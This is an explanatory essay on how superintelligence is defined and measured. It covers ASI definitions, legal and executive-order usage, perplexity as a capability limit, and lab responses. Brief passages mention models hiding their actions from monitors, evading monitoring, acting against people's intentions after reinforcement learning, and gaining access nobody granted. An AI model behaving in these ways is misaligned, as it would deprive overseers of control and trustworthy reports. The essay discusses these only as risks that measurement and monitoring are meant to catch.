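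Genewein and colleagues chose to compare ASI with a large group partly because a single ASI might run as millions of copies at once. If the comparison were with one person, it would be unclear how many machines were competing. They also wanted a clear step above AGI, which they place at roughly the ability of the median person.

The comparison is limited to the technology of 2010 because better tools, which now include AI, raise human ability. Without that limit, people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it to do the task. Genewein and colleagues think a group with ten years and the technology of 2010 could not build one.

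They considered a different test, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would pass if it performed virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. They rejected this test partly because it could set the bar much higher, since people may be able to add something even to a very powerful system. They also thought it would encourage the mistaken belief that people no longer matter once they can't improve the machine's work. Somebody would still have to get the machine to produce things people find useful and worthwhile.

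The rejected test is easier to carry out, though. A city could give the same bridge to a system working alone and to an identical system working with fifty engineers, then compare the designs. A direct test of the definition that Genewein and colleagues chose would require assembling 20,000 experts, taking away everything invented since 2010 and waiting ten years, which nobody can do. Systems therefore have to be compared with experts indirectly, for example on problems that a whole field has spent decades trying to solve.

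### Limits on any superintelligence

Even a system that passed this test could not do everything. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a message from London to Sydney takes at least 57 milliseconds. Genewein and colleagues list other physical limits, including the energy needed for computing and the time and materials needed to build things. Some experiments also have to run in real time because no simulation is accurate enough to replace them.

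Incomplete information is another limit. Measurements are never perfectly precise, and small errors grow in a system like the weather. A machine might understand storms better than any meteorologist and still be unable to say whether a particular roof will lose its tiles next March, because it would need data that nobody has collected.

Logic and mathematics also set limits. It is a theorem that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop, so more intelligence won't help. Limits on how quickly computers can solve certain problems are less secure when they depend on unproved assumptions. Until October 2026, many computer scientists assumed that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together, takes exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI's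 AI then refuted this assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof. A superintelligence couldn't do what is actually impossible, but people can be wrong about what is impossible.

Genewein and colleagues admit that these limits are little help in judging particular hopes, such as curing ageing or restoring the pre-industrial climate. No known law rules out a cure for ageing, but that doesn't show that anyone can find one.

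### Petitions, bills and an executive order

Definitions meant for governments are less strict about comparisons with experts and focus more on danger. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. That ambiguity is acceptable in a petition, but a company that had to obey the ban would need to know which meaning applied.

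The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a lower standard of performance, since its definition of artificial superintelligence includes systems that only *match* people across most domains. But they must also be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, and potentially to change themselves in ways that could escape human control. The bill includes some systems that most researchers would call AGI, and it seems to exclude the imaginary bridge designer, which never changes itself and stops when the job is done.

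The federal government uses the term much more broadly. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

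Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that, despite the new name, the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being. One of these, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". An email spam filter fits that description. The definition assumes that people supply the objectives, so on a strict reading it might not cover a machine that had acquired a final goal of its own.

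Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" more than two months after the order. Trump defended the new term by saying "It's not artificial, it's super". Giella notes that "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability.

A confusing name can have legal effects. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that courts in many jurisdictions interpret terms by their ordinary meaning, which may not be what experts mean. If officials spend years calling spam filters superintelligent, a law that bans "superintelligence" without defining it becomes harder to apply. Exact definitions, however, can become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it defined by a fixed speed, and officials had to change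 the threshold six times in a decade as ordinary computers got faster. A definition of ASI that named a particular test score could have the same problem.

### How perplexity works

A legal limit on AI ability would be easier to enforce if engineers could measure ability with one number. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a score that is lower for systems that predict text better.

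Suppose a sentence continues with four tokens, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying these gives 0.01, the probability of the whole continuation. Perplexity is 1 divided by that number, with a root taken to adjust for the length of the text. For four tokens it is the fourth root of 100, or about 3.16, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens each time. If a better model gives the tokens 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.1 and the perplexity is about 1.78. A model that always predicted the next token correctly and with certainty would score 1, the lowest possible perplexity, as ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity* explains.

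Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing well at tasks such as solving a science problem or writing a working program.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a good predictor. This is equivalent to training a good compressor, because a compressed file can use short codes for whatever the model expects. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 could compress a million tokens to about 179 kilobytes, and one with 0.76 to about 137.

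OpenAI published those two figures, among others, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns of the table convert the figures, assuming natural logarithms. The typical probability is the same kind of average as in the example above.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
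| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

A rise from 37 to 47 per cent could be the difference between GPT-3.5 and a great mathematician, because the probabilities multiply from token to token. Over 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the correct text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

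Earlier research partly supports the measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on other tasks if they had the same design and were trained on the same text. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain point.

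*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains low loss more intuitively. A judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The better the model predicts human writing, the less evidence each token gives the judge, and the longer the model can go undetected. Liu estimated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Within three years, AI systems were producing hundreds of mathematical papers. Training after pretraining and long reasoning helped make this possible, and an estimate based only on pretraining loss leaves out both.

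### The proposal and the jump in 2026

Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. For example, a laboratory that had reached a loss of 0.71 might have to stay above 0.70 until its monitoring reliably caught models that were hiding what they did.

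METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, examined the data behind the proposal. OpenAI had measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

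But the jump may overstate how fast research is advancing. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released the results of two years' ordinary research at once, with more computing power behind them. If so, part of the jump is catching up, and progress should slow once that is done. This explanation is at least as plausible as a lasting acceleration, and a few more models should show which is right.

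Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted the sample was small. OpenAI's models have also split text into tokens in different ways, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that.

Dividing text into tokens differently can change the score without changing the prediction. Suppose a model gives the word "biology" a probability of 0.4. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 2.5. If it is two tokens, "bio" with a probability of 0.5 and "logy" with 0.8, the perplexity is 1.58, although the word's probability is still 0.4. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* therefore warns against comparing models with different vocabularies. Laboratories could avoid this problem by measuring perplexity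 per character, but they would still have to agree on which text to use.

The choice of text matters because a model best predicts text that resembles its training data. A laboratory whose training data happened to resemble OpenAI's code could score well on OpenAI's sample without having a more capable model. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) introduced a test with 546 kinds of English text and code, because good predictions on one kind may not carry over to another. When Patel and Han (2026) compared training methods in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they didn't use loss because their models had learned from different collections of text. They found that better data had improved efficiency more than three times as much as better model design between 2019 and 2025.

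### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, as Mowshowitz had urged the company to do four days earlier. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

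Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores in the table measure a model's general capability after all of its training.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Close to o1's and o3's | 127 |
| o1 | Close to GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
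| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Close to GPT-4o's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. According to Mowshowitz, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 could do far more.

Kaplan also thinks a laboratory could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model stayed as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds a concern from Anthropic's reply, that laboratories could use the time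 spent waiting at a limit to find better training methods.

Kaplan would track loss, but also a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about but harder to measure, and even the existing broad measures disagree with loss. In 2026, loss fell suddenly while two indices of general capability kept to their earlier trends. Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this happened because models may differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens as they work.

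### What predicting text measures

Suppose two models have to predict the text of a bookseller's invoice. It includes the year a rare book was first published, the total of four prices, and a polite closing word. Predicting the year takes knowledge, and predicting the total takes arithmetic. One model remembers a great deal but calculates badly, and the other calculates well but remembers little.

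| Token | Probability from the model that remembers | Probability from the model that calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total price | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Closing word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity | 2.32 | 2.32 |

Perplexity measures remembering and working things out together, so it can't show how much of each ability a model has. How much each one counts depends on the text. An encyclopedia would favour a model that remembers facts, while pages of arithmetic would favour one that works out answers. OpenAI used its own unpublished code, where knowing the founding dates of museums gives little advantage. Knowing programming languages and common ways of writing software still helps, as does working out what a piece of code has to do next.

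Perplexity captures only a limited kind of reasoning. A model has to predict the total of the four prices as soon as it reaches it, without first writing out the sum. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not lower its perplexity. In Newell's terms, perplexity mostly measures preparation and misses much of the deliberation.

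So perplexity would seriously underestimate the imaginary system that stores almost no facts. The system would give low probabilities to names, dates and melting points, so its perplexity might be no better than GPT-3.5's, even if it designed better bridges than any engineering firm could. Perplexity would also underestimate Karpathy's cognitive core. If small models that look things up become the most capable ones, a limit based on perplexity won't stop them.

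Perplexity can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions, is 99.9 per cent sure each time and gets nine right. Its one mistake raises its perplexity to 2.00, the same score it would get by giving both answers a 50 per cent chance on every question. A model that is 70 per cent sure each time and gets eight right has a better score of 1.69. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model that becomes more confident must become correspondingly more accurate, or perplexity will not rank it higher. A good score is evidence of well-judged confidence, which is valuable but different from getting the most answers right.

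The scale also has no point that marks superintelligence. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it. People had to train a model that reached 0.76 and see what it did to learn that such a model could produce new mathematics.

### Famous proofs and ordinary office work

The models of late 2026 have produced extraordinary results in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that, in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a fluid under an outside force can develop infinite speeds or similar impossibilities in a finite time. They also list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Software checked every step of that proof and of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

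These results come fairly close to a natural version of the test with tens of thousands of experts. Specialists had worked on the problems for many years, some with better technology than existed in 2010, and had failed. But they never worked as a coordinated group of that size on a single assignment. The definition also requires such performance on virtually all tasks, so even surpassing experts throughout mathematics would meet only part of it.

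In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people.

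A system can solve problems no mathematician could solve and still fail to write a decent research report. One explanation is that a proof is much easier to check. If a model finds a proof only once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts give it an over 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker can discard the failures. With 5,000 drafts of a report, somebody has to read them and decide which one contains the important finding, and a model that rates its worse drafts above its better ones is poorly equipped to help.

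The difference is also related to the limits of "well-posed" problems. Someone trying to prove a famous conjecture starts with an exact statement and general agreement that it is worth proving, while an analyst at Epoch AI has to decide what is worth saying. The evidence suggests that current models are far better at solving a stated problem than at choosing what to work on, although one organisation's tasks are a small sample.

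Here is roughly how the leading systems stand against the thresholds.

| Threshold | Whether leading systems meet it |
|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI*: superhuman, narrow | Yes, for example in predicting protein structures |
| *Levels of AGI*: superhuman, general | No, since they fall short of good employees at some ordinary research |
| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | No, though some proofs come close on single problems |
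| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Arguable, because matching people in most domains is enough but the system must also be able to change itself |
| Executive order of September 2026 | Yes, along with spam filters |

Epoch AI's result doesn't rule out the "competent" level of general ability, because its staff are probably much better at this work than half of skilled adults. Testing is also becoming harder as models improve, as METR's researchers say in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A test that every model passes can't distinguish between them, and writing a harder one requires people who can recognise a good answer.

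### Whether one scale is enough

Astra and Fable 5.2, the two best-known systems Epoch AI has tested, roughly tie on its general index of benchmarks but were 17 points apart on its staff's tasks. The index alone would therefore miss a difference that would matter to employers. Genewein and colleagues expect this sort of unevenness. They treat intelligence as a continuum, formally based on the Legg-Hutter measure, but say that real systems may have jagged profiles, with some abilities far above human level and others well below it.

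Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a deeper objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think people should ask about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Humans today are far more powerful than their ancestors of 10,000 years ago because they have better technology and institutions, not better brains. On this view, how much a machine can do in the world depends on what people connect it to and let it control, so its score doesn't determine its power. For example, a mediocre program that operates a dam's gates can flood a valley, which a brilliant program that can only print proofs can't do.

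They are right that someone judging danger has to look at access as well as ability, but ability can help a system gain access. A system that is very good at finding flaws in software may be able to get access that nobody gave it, and a persuasive one may be able to talk its way to the dam's controls. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected machines to far outdo people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, and doubted that machines would greatly surpass trained people at forecasting world events or persuading others to act against their own interests. The proofs of 2026 show that advanced mathematics is one area where human limits were holding back progress. They show much less about persuasion, where no software can check the answer and the person being persuaded may refuse to listen.

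Another criticism is that only the equipment of these systems is "super". They calculate faster, remember more, run as many copies and share what they learn, but they may think in the same ways as people. Much of the evidence fits this description. The advantages of digital minds that Genewein and colleagues list include faster processing, larger working memory and exact copying. Bostrom defines speed superintelligence as a human sort of mind on faster hardware.

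People who make this criticism sometimes add that an expert can explain anything to a patient learner, so no correct answer could be beyond human understanding in principle. That may be true, but a difference in speed or memory can still prevent one person from ever understanding an answer, even if every page of the explanation is clear. If a machine's explanation ran to ten million pages, someone who read 100 pages a day would need about 274 years to finish it.

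The working definition is based only on how well a system performs, so a system can meet it whether its advantage comes from equipment or from a new kind of thought. The distinction is more useful for explaining why the system performs well. A tester can take away the search engine, shorten the context or allow only one copy, and see how much ability remains. It is usually obvious what an engineer contributes and what her handbook contributes, but a machine's memory, speed and number of copies are all adjustable, so the tester has to decide what counts as intelligence and what counts as equipment.
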